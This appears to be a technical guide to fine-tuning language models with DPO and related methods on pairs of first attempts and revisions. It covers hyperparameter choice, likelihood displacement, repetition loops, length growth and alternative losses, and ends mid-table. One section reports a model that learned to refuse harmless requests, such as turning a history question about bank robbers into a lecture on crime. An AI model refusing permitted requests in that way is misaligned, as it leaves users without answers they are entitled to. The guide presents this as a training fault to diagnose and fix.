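1. Set aside two groups of prompts that are not in the training data, one for choosing settings and one for the final result. Fix the deployment temperature and the checks, including answer length.
2. On about 200 other prompts, draw eight first attempts each at the deployment temperature and at one higher value. Revise the failures, check the revisions, and count the usable pairs and the different kinds of fault. Keep the lower temperature unless it yields too few of either.
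3. Train on the same pairs with β at 0.1, 0.03 and 0.01, each with three learning rates. For full fine-tuning, Mahadik and colleagues' shared values of 1, 2 and 4 × 10⁻⁶ are a reasonable start. For adapters, which train a small set of added weights, Hugging Face suggests about 10⁻⁵. Add β = 0.3 or higher if many labels are doubtful.
4. Pause all nine runs after 30% of the planned steps, keeping the learning-rate schedule of a full run. In Mahadik and colleagues' experiments, rankings at this point had a correlation of 0.63 to 0.90 with the final ones, depending on model size. Compare new answers, not validation losses.
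5. Finish the best three. The whole grid then takes as much training as 4.8 full runs instead of nine. If the winner is at the edge of the grid, extend the grid in that direction.
6. Repeat the winner with another random seed. If two settings are too close to separate, take the one with the lower KL divergence from the reference policy.
7. If longer training keeps widening the margins without improving new answers, compare the winner with a version that uses label smoothing, changing nothing else.

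A new round of revisions is a new dataset, so at least a few short runs around the old setting are worthwhile each time.

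## Faults during training, their signs and remedies

A DPO run on revision pairs can make a model worse while its loss falls smoothly. Five other measurements are more informative, and all of them should come from held-out pairs or prompts:

- the log-probabilities of the revision and the first attempt, plotted separately
- the margin
- the length of new answers, both the median and the share that reach the token limit
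- repetition in new answers
- the quality of new first attempts, scored by a checker or by a judge that didn't select the training pairs

Training libraries often log "rewards", which in DPO are log-ratios multiplied by β. With β at 0.1, a chosen reward of 0.47 means that the revision's log-probability has risen by 4.7 nats.

Measuring repetition doesn't require a judge. *Collapse-Resistant Constitutional AI for Small Language Models through Synthetic Revision Filtering*, a Stanford student project by Xue Zhang, proposes measuring the share of repeated word sequences. "Have a great day have a great day" contains seven two-word sequences, of which four are distinct, so its repetition rate is 3/7, or 43%. The project also defines a tail-loop rate, the share of answers whose last sentence or last four words already appeared earlier in the answer.

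### How the margin can grow while both answers become less likely

These invented numbers are for one held-out pair at different points in a run with β = 0.1. The last column is the share of new answers, over many prompts, that avoid the fault.

| Step | Log-probability of revision | Log-probability of first attempt | Margin | Loss | New answers without the fault |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −140 | −120 | 0 | 0.69 | 60% |
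| 100 | −138 | −124 | 6 | 0.44 | 67% |
| 300 | −143 | −137 | 14 | 0.22 | 65% |
| 600 | −155 | −159 | 24 | 0.09 | 52% |

The margin and the loss improve in every row, and by step 600 the revision is more likely than the first attempt. But the revision is 15 nats less likely than it was before training, a factor of about 3 million, and the model's new answers are worse than at the start. Someone watching only the loss would keep the last checkpoint, although the best one is near step 100.

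Log-ratios measured early in training can mislead. On 100 held-out pairs from each of their four datasets, D'Oosterlinck and colleagues found that DPO's log-ratios at first followed those of APO-zero, which raises the probability of the chosen answer, and later those of APO-down, which lowers it.

In *Unintentional Unalignment* (2024), Razin, Malladi and colleagues named this fall in the chosen answer's probability "likelihood displacement". Probabilities add up to one, so any probability the two stored answers lose must go to other answers. Razin and colleagues call the displacement benign if those answers are as good as the chosen one, and catastrophic if they are much worse. A drop in the revision's log-probability is therefore a reason to read the model's new answers, not proof of harm.

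The simplest experiments in "Unintentional Unalignment" (Razin et al., 2024) used one prompt and one-word answers. Training OLMo-1B, a small open model, to prefer "No" to "Never" lowered the probability of "No" from 85% to 1%, and "Yes" was among the words that gained most. Training Llama-3-8B to prefer "Yes" to "No" lowered the probability of "Yes" from 99% to 3%, but this was mostly harmless because the gains went to variants such as lowercase "yes".

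DPO can favour a word that is neither the chosen nor the rejected one because of how a model scores words. Each word has a vector, and its score depends on how well that vector matches the model's internal state. DPO moves the state in the direction of the chosen word's vector minus the rejected word's. Suppose "No" is chosen and "Never" is rejected, and the vectors have a single dimension, agreement, on which "Never" is −2, "No" is −1 and "Yes" is +1. The difference between "No" and "Never" is +1, so the state moves towards agreement and the score of "Yes" rises most. The score of "No" rises relative to "Never", which reduces the loss, but both fall relative to "Yes".

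Full answers can fail in the same way. Razin and colleagues had Llama-3-8B-Instruct write two answers to each unsafe prompt in a set, then trained it to prefer refusals. For more than 70% of the prompts, both answers were already refusals. After DPO, the model's refusal rate on the training prompts fell from 74.4% to 33.4%, with similar drops on test prompts.

### One corrected word, token by token

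Pairs of nearly identical answers are a particular concern because the Smaug paper (Pal and colleagues, 2024) linked small edit distances to falling probabilities for the chosen answer. That paper also introduced a modified loss called DPO-Positive. *A Common Pitfall of Margin-based Language Model Alignment* (Yuan, Zeng and colleagues, 2024) adopted the Smaug paper's assumptions and derived the effect of one DPO step at each position when two answers differ by a single word.

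In the egg pair, the revision changes "Boil it for 16 minutes" to "Boil it for 6 minutes". The shared opening cancels, as it did in the restaurant pair. At the number, training raises the probability of "6" and lowers that of "16", as intended.

The problem starts after the number, where "minutes" appears in both answers but in different contexts, so the contributions no longer cancel. DPO pushes the probability of "minutes" up after "6" and down after "16". Each push is proportional to one minus the word's probability. If "minutes" has a 95% probability after "6" and 90% after "16", the upward push is 0.05 and the downward push is 0.10. The two contexts are so alike that the model can't adjust one probability without affecting the other, so the larger downward push lowers both.

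As a simplified example, suppose there are two possible words at each position, and the model uses the same adjustable scores for the original and the revision. If the correct "6" starts at 12% and the wrong "16" at 88%, one small step raises the log-probability of "6" by 1.76 times the step size and lowers that of "minutes" by 0.005 times the step size. But if a later word has a 60% probability after the right number and 30% after the wrong one, its log-probability falls by 0.24 times the step size. Eight such words together lose more than "6" gains. Text that depends heavily on the corrected word, such as the rest of a calculation, is most at risk.

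The gain at the correction is also limited. Raising the correction's probability from 12% to 100% adds only 2.1 nats to the revision's log-probability, whereas the log-probability of the later words can keep falling as long as training continues.

Yuan, Zeng and colleagues checked the pattern by training GPT-2 small, an early language model, to label the sentiment of tweets. When the answers were just "Positive" and "Negative", the probability of the chosen answer rose. It fell when both answers continued with "sentiment", and fell further when they continued with "sentiment based on my judgement". Their general formula didn't predict either fall, which they attributed to the formula being an approximation.

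That formula is still useful for reading a log. Write $g_w$ and $g_l$ for the gradients of the two log-probabilities. A small DPO step changes them by amounts proportional to

$$\Delta\log\pi(y_w)\propto \|g_w\|^2-g_w\cdot g_l,\qquad \Delta\log\pi(y_l)\propto g_w\cdot g_l-\|g_l\|^2$$

If $\|g_w\|^2$ is 10, $\|g_l\|^2$ is 16 and the overlap $g_w\cdot g_l$ is 12, the revision changes by −2 and the first attempt by −4. The margin grows by 2 although both answers fall. If the two squared lengths are swapped, both answers rise. The revision rises and the first attempt falls only when the overlap is smaller than both squared lengths. Yuan, Zeng and colleagues often found that the rejected answer had the larger gradient, as in the first example, where both answers fall.

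### Why small edits are still worth making

A small edit makes it clear what the model should learn, but it also leaves more shared text whose probability plain DPO can lower. This second effect conflicts with the advice to change as little as possible.

The evidence that small edits cause displacement is mixed, though. Razin and colleagues trained models on groups of UltraFeedback pairs with different edit distances, and edit distance didn't predict which groups would suffer. A measure based on the model's hidden states did. If $H_w$ and $H_l$ are the sums of those states over the chosen and rejected answers, the score is

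$$\mathrm{CHES}=H_w\cdot H_l-\|H_w\|^2$$

Higher scores went with larger falls in the chosen answer's log-probability. But UltraFeedback's answers come from different models, so even the answers in its closest pairs may differ more than a first attempt and its careful revision. The test therefore doesn't show that one-word corrections avoid this fall.

Razin and colleagues prevented the loss of refusals by training only on the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-corrected scores. Keeping up to 15% of the pairs also worked, but beyond that refusal rates fell again. The filter is less attractive for revision data because it favours pairs whose two responses the model represents differently, so it could discard the most careful edits.

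Larger edits would also be a poor solution, because they bring back the greetings and extra headings that DPO readily learns. It seems better to keep the edits small and use the loss to keep the revision's probability from falling. CLAIR's revisions did much better with APO-zero than with plain DPO, which fits this view, although D'Oosterlinck and colleagues didn't show that displacement caused the difference.

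### Changing the loss

An earlier checkpoint or a lower learning rate is easy to try and should come first. If new answers still get worse as the revision's log-probability falls, the loss may need to change.

#### DPO-Positive

DPO-Positive subtracts a penalty whenever the chosen answer is less likely than under the reference policy:

$$-\log\sigma\Big(\beta\big[m-\lambda\max(0,-h_\theta(y_w))\big]\Big)$$

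At step 600 in the invented run, the revision's log-ratio is −15 and the margin is 24. With λ = 2.5, the penalty is 37.5, which reduces the bracketed term to −13.5 and raises the loss from 0.09 to 1.58. The model can no longer lower its loss by making both answers less likely. While the penalty is active, the gradient raises the revision's log-probability 3.5 times as strongly as it lowers the first attempt's.

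The extra computation is negligible, but λ needs tuning, and the penalty's position in the loss varies between papers. *Rethinking DPO* (Cho, Oh and colleagues, 2025) puts it inside the bracket that β multiplies, as above, while *Bielik 11B v2 Technical Report* (Ociepa, Flis and colleagues, 2025) puts it outside. At β = 0.05, the same λ is 20 times as strong outside the bracket as inside, so anyone copying a value should check where the code puts the penalty.

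The penalty also falls to zero once the revision is back at its starting probability. It applies to the answer as a whole, so a gain of 5 nats on a greeting can offset a loss of 5 nats in the text after the correction. Cho and colleagues add that the loss can still approach its minimum if the rejected answer's probability falls towards zero, even when the chosen answer's probability doesn't rise.

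Bielik 11B v2, a Polish language model, later used DPO-Positive at large scale. Its developers chose it after trying DPO, PPO, KTO, ORPO and SimPO, and set β = 0.05 and λ = 2.5. They scored the training pairs with large models, kept those with a score gap of at least two points out of ten, and reviewed them by hand, which left about 72,000 pairs. The report's account of training gives no scores comparing DPO-Positive with plain DPO. The data included "manually corrected examples", but the corrections it describes are to labels and scores, so Bielik did not test the method on revision pairs. The closest test is RISE, whose SFT term, like DPO-Positive's penalty, applied only when the chosen answer fell below its starting probability.

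#### An added likelihood term

A simpler remedy adds ordinary SFT on the revision:

$$\mathcal{L}=\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}}-\alpha\log\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)$$

The gradient that raises the revision's log-probability then has weight $\beta\,\sigma(-\beta m)+\alpha$. The $\alpha$ term also acts on the shared opening, which DPO can't affect directly. *TAB-PO* (2026) makes this point about structured outputs, where the model may assign low probability to tokens that both answers share.

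The disadvantage is that the likelihood term keeps its weight, α, throughout training, while DPO's push weakens as the margin grows. With β = 0.1 and α = 0.1, the likelihood term pushes twice as hard as DPO at the start and 12 times as hard by a margin of 24. Late in training, the model therefore mostly learns to imitate the revision, including any flourishes the reviser added. Cho and colleagues compared several values of α on a toy problem with two answer probabilities. At 0.1 or below, the loss behaved like plain DPO, and at 10 it pulled the model far from the reference policy. The right value also depends on whether the code sums or averages the term over tokens, because averaging makes it 200 times weaker for a 200-token answer.

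This remedy has been used the most on revision pairs. SPaR included the term but didn't report results without it. *Reflect, Rewrite, Repeat* got much better results from DPO with SFT on the corrected solutions than from DPO alone. Razin and colleagues found that the term also prevented the drop in refusals, although filtering the pairs raised refusal rates more.

#### Anchored Preference Optimization

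D'Oosterlinck and colleagues designed Anchored Preference Optimization (APO) to control the direction in which each answer moves. With $r=\beta h_\theta$, the two losses are

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{APO-zero}}=-\sigma(r_w)+\sigma(r_l),\qquad \mathcal{L}_{\text{APO-down}}=\sigma(r_w)-\sigma(r_w-r_l)$$

APO-zero raises the probability of the chosen answer and lowers that of the rejected one, while APO-down lowers both, the rejected one more. APO-zero is suitable when the chosen answers are better than what the model already writes, as with checked revisions of its own first attempts. APO-down is suitable when they are worse, which may be the case with corrections of an older, weaker system's output.

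APO-zero's first step has the same direction as DPO's and half the size, so it can't guarantee that the revision's probability rises. The methods differ later because APO-zero's push on each answer is proportional to $\sigma(r)(1-\sigma(r))$, which shrinks as that answer moves away from its starting probability. At step 600, APO-zero would push the revision up nearly eight times as hard as it would push the first attempt down, whereas DPO still pushes both equally. APO-zero is better at preventing a large fall than at reversing one, because if the revision had already fallen by 50 nats, the upward push would be less than 3% of its original strength.

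APO adds no new coefficient, and CLAIR tests it directly on revision pairs. Its main drawback is that a β and learning rate tuned for DPO may not suit it. Choosing the wrong version can also do harm, as training on CLAIR's revisions with APO-down made the model worse.

#### Limiting or reweighting the rejected answer

Cho and colleagues propose Bounded-DPO, which replaces the policy's probability for the rejected answer with a mixture of the policy and the reference policy. With an equal mixture, pushing the rejected answer's probability to zero adds at most 0.69 nats to the margin, so any further gain has to come from raising the chosen answer's probability. For a single pair, they prove that the chosen answer's probability never drops below half its starting value as long as the loss keeps falling. However, the optimum for that pair gives the chosen answer, here the stored revision, a probability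 of 100%, so the method can also encourage memorisation.

Other methods weight tokens separately, which suits revisions because a program can find the changed words. *Bridging and Modeling Correlations in Pairwise Data for Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) finds the changed words with an edit-distance algorithm. *TD-DPO* (2026), on dialogue for autism interventions, builds pairs that differ in a few key tokens and weights those tokens differently from the shared ones.

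*GAW-PO* calculates how much penalising each rejected token would interfere with learning the chosen answer, and weakens the penalty more where the interference is greater. On a 7B model, it raised the average over 11 benchmarks from 41.0 with DPO to 42.0. At β = 0.002, plain DPO lost almost all its performance, while the weighted version reached 47.8. The weights took 63 GPU-hours to compute, more than the 40 needed for a training run, though later runs can reuse them. Rejected tokens get weights between 0.27 and 0.73, while chosen tokens keep a weight of 1, so the terms for an opening shared by both answers no longer cancel and training slightly raises its probability. Random or uniform weights with the same average did worse, which suggests that this effect doesn't fully explain the improvement. The pairs came from a general preference dataset and weren't revisions.

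### The collapse of a small Constitutional AI model

In *Constitution or Collapse?*, Xue Zhang (2025) repeated Anthropic's Constitutional AI method with Llama 3-8B and DPO. The final model sometimes ended an answer by wishing the user a great day over and over. Zhang did not train on revision pairs, so this result is not direct evidence against using DPO on them.

The model first revised its own answers to harmful prompts, and Zhang used about 10,000 of these revisions for SFT only. The fine-tuned model then wrote two new answers to each prompt, GPT-4o picked the less harmful one, and DPO trained the model on about 5,000 of those pairs. Zhang attributed the loops to the SFT stage, where many revisions contained strings of repeated emojis. This is plausible, but Zhang didn't retrain without the emojis to confirm it. Zhang also proposes that self-improvement emerges only in larger models, but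 results from one 8B model trained on flawed data are weak evidence for that.

The later student project, by the same author, tested the proposed clean-up. GPT-4o-mini removed emojis, loops and cut-off endings from the revisions, then from both sampled answers in every DPO pair. Its instructions were to keep each answer's meaning and its decision to help or refuse. These pairs weren't revision pairs in the usual sense either, because GPT-4o still chose between two separate answers, neither of which was a correction of the other.

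Training on 9,844 cleaned pairs was stable. The logged rewards correspond to a rise of 4.7 nats for the chosen answers and 0.9 for the rejected ones, so both became more likely. Entropy, a measure of how varied the model's word choices are, fell only from 1.20 to 1.14. But according to the project, its curves resemble the healthy part of an earlier run that ended in collapse. The project also stopped before testing repetition, helpfulness or safety on held-out prompts, so it is still unclear whether cleaning the data cured the loops.

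For revision pairs, it makes sense to clean the revision and leave the first attempt as the model wrote it. If the first attempt loops and the revision doesn't, training on the pair teaches the model to stop looping. Cleaning both versions would remove the difference the model learns from.

### Answers that keep getting longer

A growing median length usually means that the revisions are longer than the first attempts. If the median is stable but more answers reach the token limit, the cause is more likely loops. The mean length can rise in both cases, so it isn't enough to tell them apart.

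The choice of loss affects how much a length difference in the data lengthens the model's answers. On the CLAIR revisions, DPO lengthened answers almost twice as much as APO-zero did. A paired version of KTO added 160 characters, APO-down added 2,559 and SFT added 6,108. CLAIR's length filter didn't prevent these increases, so removing extreme cases isn't enough.

The direct remedy for length bias is to balance the data. If 70% of the revisions are longer than their first attempts, developers can ask the reviser to shorten some of them without losing the correction, and drop others until the split is about even. Some losses also correct for length, but they treat necessary detail and padding alike. Judges that favour long answers can hide the problem, so quality comparisons should include answers of similar length.

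### Refusals learned and lost

Safety revisions can teach a model to refuse harmless requests, even when each step follows its instruction to reduce harm. In *Constitution or Collapse?*, a model was asked which bank robbers were most effective at getting away with it. It first gave a list of historical figures, starting with John Dillinger. The model's critique was that the answer contained nothing offensive, but the question hinted at admiration for criminals. The revision replaced the list with a reminder that crime is serious. In the later DPO stage, GPT-4o compared two evasive answers to the same question and preferred the one with an apology and a refusal.

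The trained model complied with 42% of a set of harmful requests, down from 71%. Its average score on MT-Bench fell from 6.05 to 5.46. Zhang attributes the drop to the model declining some toxic questions, but MT-Bench consists of ordinary conversation. Most of the drop was in the second turn, where the score fell from 5.28 to 4.28, so loops or training on single exchanges may also have contributed. MT-Bench doesn't count refusals, so its scores can't show whether refusals caused the drop.

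Refusals should be measured on two sets of prompts, one harmful and one that only sounds harmful, such as a question about how to kill a computer process. They should rise on the first set and stay low on the second. If they rise on both, the remedy is to remove pairs whose first attempt was harmless and add pairs in which a helpful answer replaces a needless refusal. If refusals fall on the harmful set, as in Razin and colleagues' experiment, the data should be checked for pairs in which both answers refuse. Such pairs add little because the revision only rewords the refusal, and training on them can make the model comply with harmful requests.

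### A guide to common faults

The first remedies here are the cheapest reasonable ones, and most of them change the data before the loss.

| Sign | Likely cause | First thing to try |
|---|---|---|
| The revision's log-probability falls, but new answers improve | Benign displacement | Change nothing, and keep reading new answers |
| The revision's log-probability falls, and new answers get worse | Harmful displacement | Return to an earlier checkpoint, then try APO-zero or a small likelihood term |
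| The margin grows, but the fault remains | The model is learning differences in wording | Find which tokens produce the margin, and restore the original wording around the correction |
| Median length rises | Revisions are longer than first attempts | Balance the lengths in the data |
| Endings repeat, or more answers reach the token limit | Loops in the revisions or in earlier SFT data | Clean the revisions, and test the model from before DPO for the same loops |
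| The model refuses harmless requests | Safety revisions of answers that were already harmless | Remove those pairs, and add pairs that prefer a helpful answer to a needless refusal |
| The model starts answering harmful requests | Pairs in which both answers refuse | Remove those pairs |
| Training diverges, as it did on the over-pruned agent records | Revisions far from what the policy writes, or too high a learning rate | Lower the learning rate, then try SFT on the revisions before DPO |

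## Other ways to train on the same revisions

The record of a revision usually contains a prompt, a first attempt, feedback and the revision. DPO uses everything except the feedback. SFT on the revisions uses only the prompt and the revision. Training the model to revise adds the first attempt to the prompt. Distillation from feedback gives a copy of the model the feedback and trains the model to answer as that copy would.

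The table compares their training compute for a 100-token prompt, 200-token answers and 50 tokens of feedback. Each token counts as three units in a training pass and one unit when a frozen model scores it.

| Method | What the model sees | What it learns | Compute relative to SFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT on revisions | Prompt | To write the revision | 1 |
| DPO | Prompt | To prefer the revision to the first attempt | 2.7 |
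| Training to revise, with DPO | Prompt and first attempt | To prefer a good revision to a worse one | 4.4 |
| Distillation from feedback | Prompt | To match a copy that has read the feedback | 1.4, plus sampling a new attempt |

These figures exclude the work of producing the feedback and revisions. Some forms of distillation need no written revision, and the work this saves can offset the compute used for sampling during training.

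### SFT on the revisions alone

A model can learn a correction through SFT without seeing the first attempt. In the egg example, raising the probability of "6" also lowers that of "16". SFT also raises the revision's probability directly, which avoids the likelihood displacement seen with DPO. It is weaker on small edits because it gives every token the same weight. If a 200-token revision corrects one number, the other 199 tokens are mostly text the model would have written anyway.

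Constitutional AI used its revisions this way. SFT gained little from CLAIR's revisions, but it beat DPO in *Reflect, Rewrite, Repeat*.

*Principled Fine-tuning of LLMs from User-Edits* (Misra, Pacchiano and colleagues, 2026) gives a more detailed comparison. Llama 3.1 8B wrote summaries and emails, and a larger model played a user who edited them to suit hidden preferences, such as bullet points or a question-and-answer style. The user applied every relevant preference in one version of the data (full edits) and a random selection each time in the other (partial edits). The trained models then wrote first attempts for 200 new tasks, and the user applied every preference to those. The scores measure the amount of editing relative to the length of the answer, so lower is better.

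| Training | Summaries, full edits | Summaries, partial edits | Emails, full edits | Emails, partial edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.51 | 0.49 |
| SFT | 0.54 | 0.93 | 0.42 | 0.45 |
| DPO | 1.08 | 0.83 | 0.34 | 0.34 |
| DPO and SFT together | 0.21 | 0.36 | 0.34 | 0.49 |

Neither SFT nor DPO was better in every case. The combined loss did by far the best on summaries, but with partial edits to emails it barely improved on the untrained model.

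Some of DPO's poor results may come from unstable training. Models trained with DPO, with or without the SFT term, tended to repeat text until they reached the token limit, and the researchers trimmed the repetition before scoring. They also chose settings by the loss on held-out edits, not by the quality of new answers. DPO's lead on partially edited summaries is doubtful because it disappeared when a different model simulated the user at test time (0.78 for DPO, 0.77 for SFT).

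Misra and colleagues also offer a theory of when SFT should fall short. They prove that if an edit has at least a chance $\gamma$ of producing the ideal answer, whatever the first attempt, one round of editing leaves at most a fraction $1-\gamma$ of the original distance between the policy and the ideal one. SFT imitates the edited answers, so it keeps whatever distance remains, which is at most half the original when $\gamma$ is 0.5 but could be 90% when $\gamma$ is 0.1.

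DPO trains the model in the direction of the edits and can change its answers more than any single edit did. This helps when each edit fixes only part of the problem, but DPO can also overshoot, as it did with the bold headings. The guarantee for DPO holds only if the training pairs cover the kinds of answer the policy might move towards, which is hard to check in practice.

### Keeping the first attempt in the prompt

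*ReAlign* (Chen, Guo and colleagues, 2025) trains policies of 1B and 3B parameters using an 8B reviser. The policy writes five answers to a user's request, the reviser rewrites each one, and a reward model picks the best and worst rewrites. These become the chosen and rejected answers to a training prompt that contains the request and the policy's best original answer. ReAlign also trains on ordinary pairs of the policy's own answers.

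The first attempt is therefore never the rejected answer, and each prompt needs at least two revisions of different quality. For example, SPaR's separately trained refiner produced failed revisions during its search that could serve as the rejected answers.

The argument for this format is about the gap between the log-probabilities that each method's own reference policy assigns to the chosen and rejected answers before preference training.

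| Type of pair | Average gap (nats) | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Two answers from stronger models | −81.7 | 254.7 |
| Two answers from the policy | +8.0 | 99.8 |
| Two revisions, with the first attempt in the prompt | +19.2 | 135.1 |

Chen and colleagues argue that pairs with large negative gaps dominate the gradient and destabilise training. DPO gives every pair the same weight at the start of training, so this would have to happen because unlikely text has larger gradients. The +19.2 also comes from comparing two revisions, so it doesn't measure the gap between a revision and its first attempt.

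On the benchmarks, ReAlign with the DPO loss usually did better than DPO on either of the other two types of pair. AlpacaEval scores are length-controlled win rates, and Arena-Hard scores include a correction for style.

| Policy | AlpacaEval: own answers | Stronger models' answers | ReAlign | Arena-Hard: own answers | Stronger models' answers | ReAlign |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 33.2 | 45.7 | 50.2 | 22.9 | 23.1 | 28.5 |
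| Qwen 2.5 3B | 24.8 | 37.7 | 44.0 | 38.2 | 35.3 | 35.5 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 16.0 | 20.4 | 25.4 | 7.0 | 7.5 | 9.3 |

ReAlign's lead over a simpler baseline, which mixed the policy's own pairs with pairs from stronger models, depends partly on the judge. For the 3B Llama model, ReAlign led by 4.5 points on AlpacaEval with the original GPT-4 judge, but by only 0.3 with GPT-4o.

An ablation used the same reviser's outputs with and without the first attempt in the prompt. Trained on these pairs alone, the 3B Llama model scored 47.6 with the first attempt and 48.0 without it. When the researchers added the policy's own pairs, the model scored 50.2 with the first attempt and 47.7 without it. Most of the gain therefore came from the rewrites, and putting the first attempt in the prompt added 2.5 points at most. Someone who only wants better first attempts can reasonably leave it out.

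#### One model that answers and revises

Choi, Ahmadian and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Improving Robust Preference Optimization*, train one model to do both jobs with a method called SRPO. Let $h(y\mid c)$ be the log-ratio of answer $y$ in context $c$. The main loss for a preferred answer $y_w$ and a dispreferred one $y_l$ is

$$\Big(\beta\big[h(y_w\mid x)-h(y_l\mid x)+h(y_w\mid x,y_l)-h(y_l\mid x,y_w)\big]-1\Big)^2$$

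The first two terms form the usual DPO margin. The third rewards the model for writing the better answer after seeing the worse one, and the fourth penalises it for writing the worse answer after seeing the better one. As in IPO, the square gives the total a finite target, here 1/β. SRPO adds a second loss that trains only revision.

The researchers trained LLaMA-7B on human preferences between summaries of Reddit posts and tested it on news articles. SRPO's first attempts beat human-written summaries 10.5 percentage points more often than DPO's did, and five rounds of revision widened the lead to 15.2 points. However, SRPO used a β of 0.01 and DPO used 0.1, which may explain some of the gap.

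In a second experiment, Choi and colleagues tuned β and the learning rate for every method. On Arena-Hard's 500 prompts, SRPO's first attempts then won only 53.7% of comparisons with DPO's and 51.1% with IPO's. After each model had revised its answers once, SRPO won 67.5% against DPO, so its advantage is clearer in revising. All of these experiments used ordinary preference pairs. SRPO's derivation assumes that the two answers in a pair are sampled independently, but a revision depends on the first attempt.

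#### Does practice at revising improve first attempts?

Using reinforcement learning to train a model on its revisions often does little to improve its first attempts. *Expanding the Capabilities of Reinforcement Learning via Text Feedback* (Song, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared one-turn and two-turn versions of GRPO, a reinforcement learning method that samples several answers to a prompt and favours those that score above the group's average. In the two-turn version, the model also revised its answer after reading a critique. On most tests, its first attempts were about as good as after one-turn training. The exception was a puzzle called Binary Matrix, where accuracy was 95.0% after two-turn training and 12.5% after one-turn training.

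*Self-Distillation Zero* (He, Kaur and colleagues, 2026) similarly found that SFT on the revising task alone made a model better at revising but barely improved its direct answers. ReAlign may have done better because of what it was tested on, since a preferred style of chat answer probably carries over from revising to answering more easily than mathematical skill does.

### Learning from a copy that has read the feedback

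Song and colleagues propose RLTF-SD, which uses the same texts as a revision pair. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct answers a prompt, a much larger Qwen model criticises the answer, and Llama revises it. Training then changes the probability of the revision given the prompt alone. The weight on each revision is its reward minus the average reward of the first attempts. If two of eight first attempts are right, a correct revision gets a weight of 0.75 and a wrong one gets −0.25.

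If the critiques made all eight revisions correct, subtracting the revisions' own average would give each a weight of zero, and the model would learn nothing from them. RLTF-SD is close to SFT on the revisions, but it also learns from revisions that fail. SFT on only the correct revisions did worse than RLTF-SD in the same experiments.

Another version, RLTF-FM, trains the model to predict the critique, which DPO would discard. First-attempt accuracy after training was as follows.

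| Test | Untrained | GRPO, one turn | RLTF-SD | RLTF-FM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knights and Knaves (logic puzzles) | 5.8% | 37.3% | 80.2% | 88.0% |
| Shortest Path (puzzles) | 3.4% | 38.5% | 83.0% | 90.5% |
| MATH-500, after training on a set called DAPO | 37.6% | 52.6% | 54.8% | 56.7% |

The gains are very large on puzzles and small on mathematics. One-turn GRPO did not use the 235B critic, so some of the difference may come from information the critic provided.

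#### SDPO step by step

Hübotter, Lübeck and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation*, introduced SDPO, which is a form of on-policy self-distillation, not of DPO. It skips the written revision and learns from the feedback directly:

1. The model samples several answers to a prompt, and a program tests them.
2. A copy of the model receives the prompt with feedback added. This can be an error message, a passing answer from the same group, or both.
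3. The copy doesn't write a new answer. It goes through the original one and, at each position, gives every possible next token a probability. The model does the same without the feedback.
4. The loss at each position is the KL divergence between the two sets of probabilities. Its gradient changes only the model.
5. The copy's weights follow the model's slowly, and the next batch uses fresh answers.

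For a possible next token $v$ at position $t$, the training signal is

$$A_t(v)=\log\pi(v\mid x,f,y_{<t})-\log\pi(v\mid x,y_{<t})$$

where $f$ is the feedback. A positive value means that the feedback made the token more likely, so training raises its probability.

In one of their examples, the prompt asks for a Python function that returns all numbers from 1 to $n$. The model writes `range(1, n + 1)`, and the feedback is not to include $n$. Suppose, with invented numbers, that after `range(1, n` the model gives `+` a probability of 90% and a closing bracket 10%, while the copy gives `+` 10% and the bracket 90%. The signal is then −2.2 for `+` and +2.2 for the bracket. Earlier in the function, where the two agree, it is close to zero.

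DPO uses only one weight for the whole pair, whereas SDPO gives each possible token at each position a signal with its own size and direction. To save memory, SDPO handles only the 100 most likely tokens separately and groups the rest.

The finer signal also has a risk, because $A_t$ is almost the same quantity as $g_t$, the earlier measure for finding tokens that depended on the feedback. SDPO trains on exactly those tokens, so it trains directly on any information that leaks from the feedback. The Python example shows the context gap, because the prompt has no instruction to leave out $n$.

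#### How well SDPO works

The main test used 131 recent competition problems from LiveCodeBench. Qwen3-8B solved 27.9% of them before training, 41.2% after GRPO and 48.8% after SDPO. SFT on successful answers from the copy that had seen feedback reached 42.7% and needed twice as many generated answers. SFT also harmed unrelated abilities slightly more than SDPO did. The average score on four other measures fell from 43.5 before training to 41.4 after SFT and 42.4 after SDPO. Although the final score included unit tests that training had not used, training and testing used the same problems, so the result is weak evidence about new problems.

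The experiments on science questions and tool use did hold out questions for testing. SDPO averaged 70.2% and GRPO 66.6% across two models and five subjects. About 70% of SDPO's advantage came from one of the ten comparisons, chemistry with Olmo3-7B, and GRPO scored higher in three others.

Several ablations are useful for anyone with a set of revisions:

- **What the copy sees.** On the coding problems, error messages alone gave 39.9%, a passing answer alone 42.6%, and both together 48.3%. Adding the failed attempt lowered this to 44.5%, because the copy tended to repeat it. A stored revision could take the place of the passing answer, though nobody has shown that it works as well.
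- **Whether the copy changes.** A copy that always had the model's latest weights made training diverge, with a best score of 36.1%. A frozen copy reached 48.8% and slowly changing ones reached about 50%.
- **Model size.** SDPO's lead over GRPO grew with the size of the model, and a 1.5B Qwen 2.5 model did worse with SDPO than with GRPO. A small model may not understand the feedback well enough to teach itself.

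Averaging the signal over the whole answer still beat GRPO, so some of the benefit comes from the feedback itself rather than from giving each token its own signal.

#### When the only feedback is pass or fail

SD-Zero, a method from He and colleagues, uses less information. In the first phase, a program marks each of the model's answers right or wrong. The model then rephrases the right ones and tries again on the wrong ones. SFT on about 6,000 successful revisions teaches it both to revise and to write out the full sequence of attempt, change of mind and correction, which makes its answers long. In the second phase, a frozen copy of the model is given the model's new attempt and whether it was right, then scores that attempt token by token, as in SDPO. The model learns to match the copy, and its answers become about half as long.

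Qwen3-4B's average score on eight mathematics and coding tests rose from 49.8% to 57.6% after the first phase and to 60.3% after the second. The average reached 53.1% with GRPO, 50.0% with SFT on solutions from the stronger DeepSeek-R1, and 54.3% with SFT on the model's own correct answers. The researchers matched the number of generated answers, which limited GRPO to a single pass through the data.

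The second phase achieved little without the first, which teaches the copy to depart from wrong answers. That earlier training may explain why SD-Zero can show the copy a failed attempt, while SDPO does better without one. Extending the method to models that reason at length is an open problem, because a false start in a long chain of reasoning isn't necessarily a mistake.

#### Results from a different group

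In *MulFeRL*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) ran several of these methods on the same 4,000 mathematics problems. GPT-4o supplied written feedback for the methods that used it. The scores are averages over eight tests.

| Training | Qwen 2.5 7B | Qwen3 4B |
|---|---|---|
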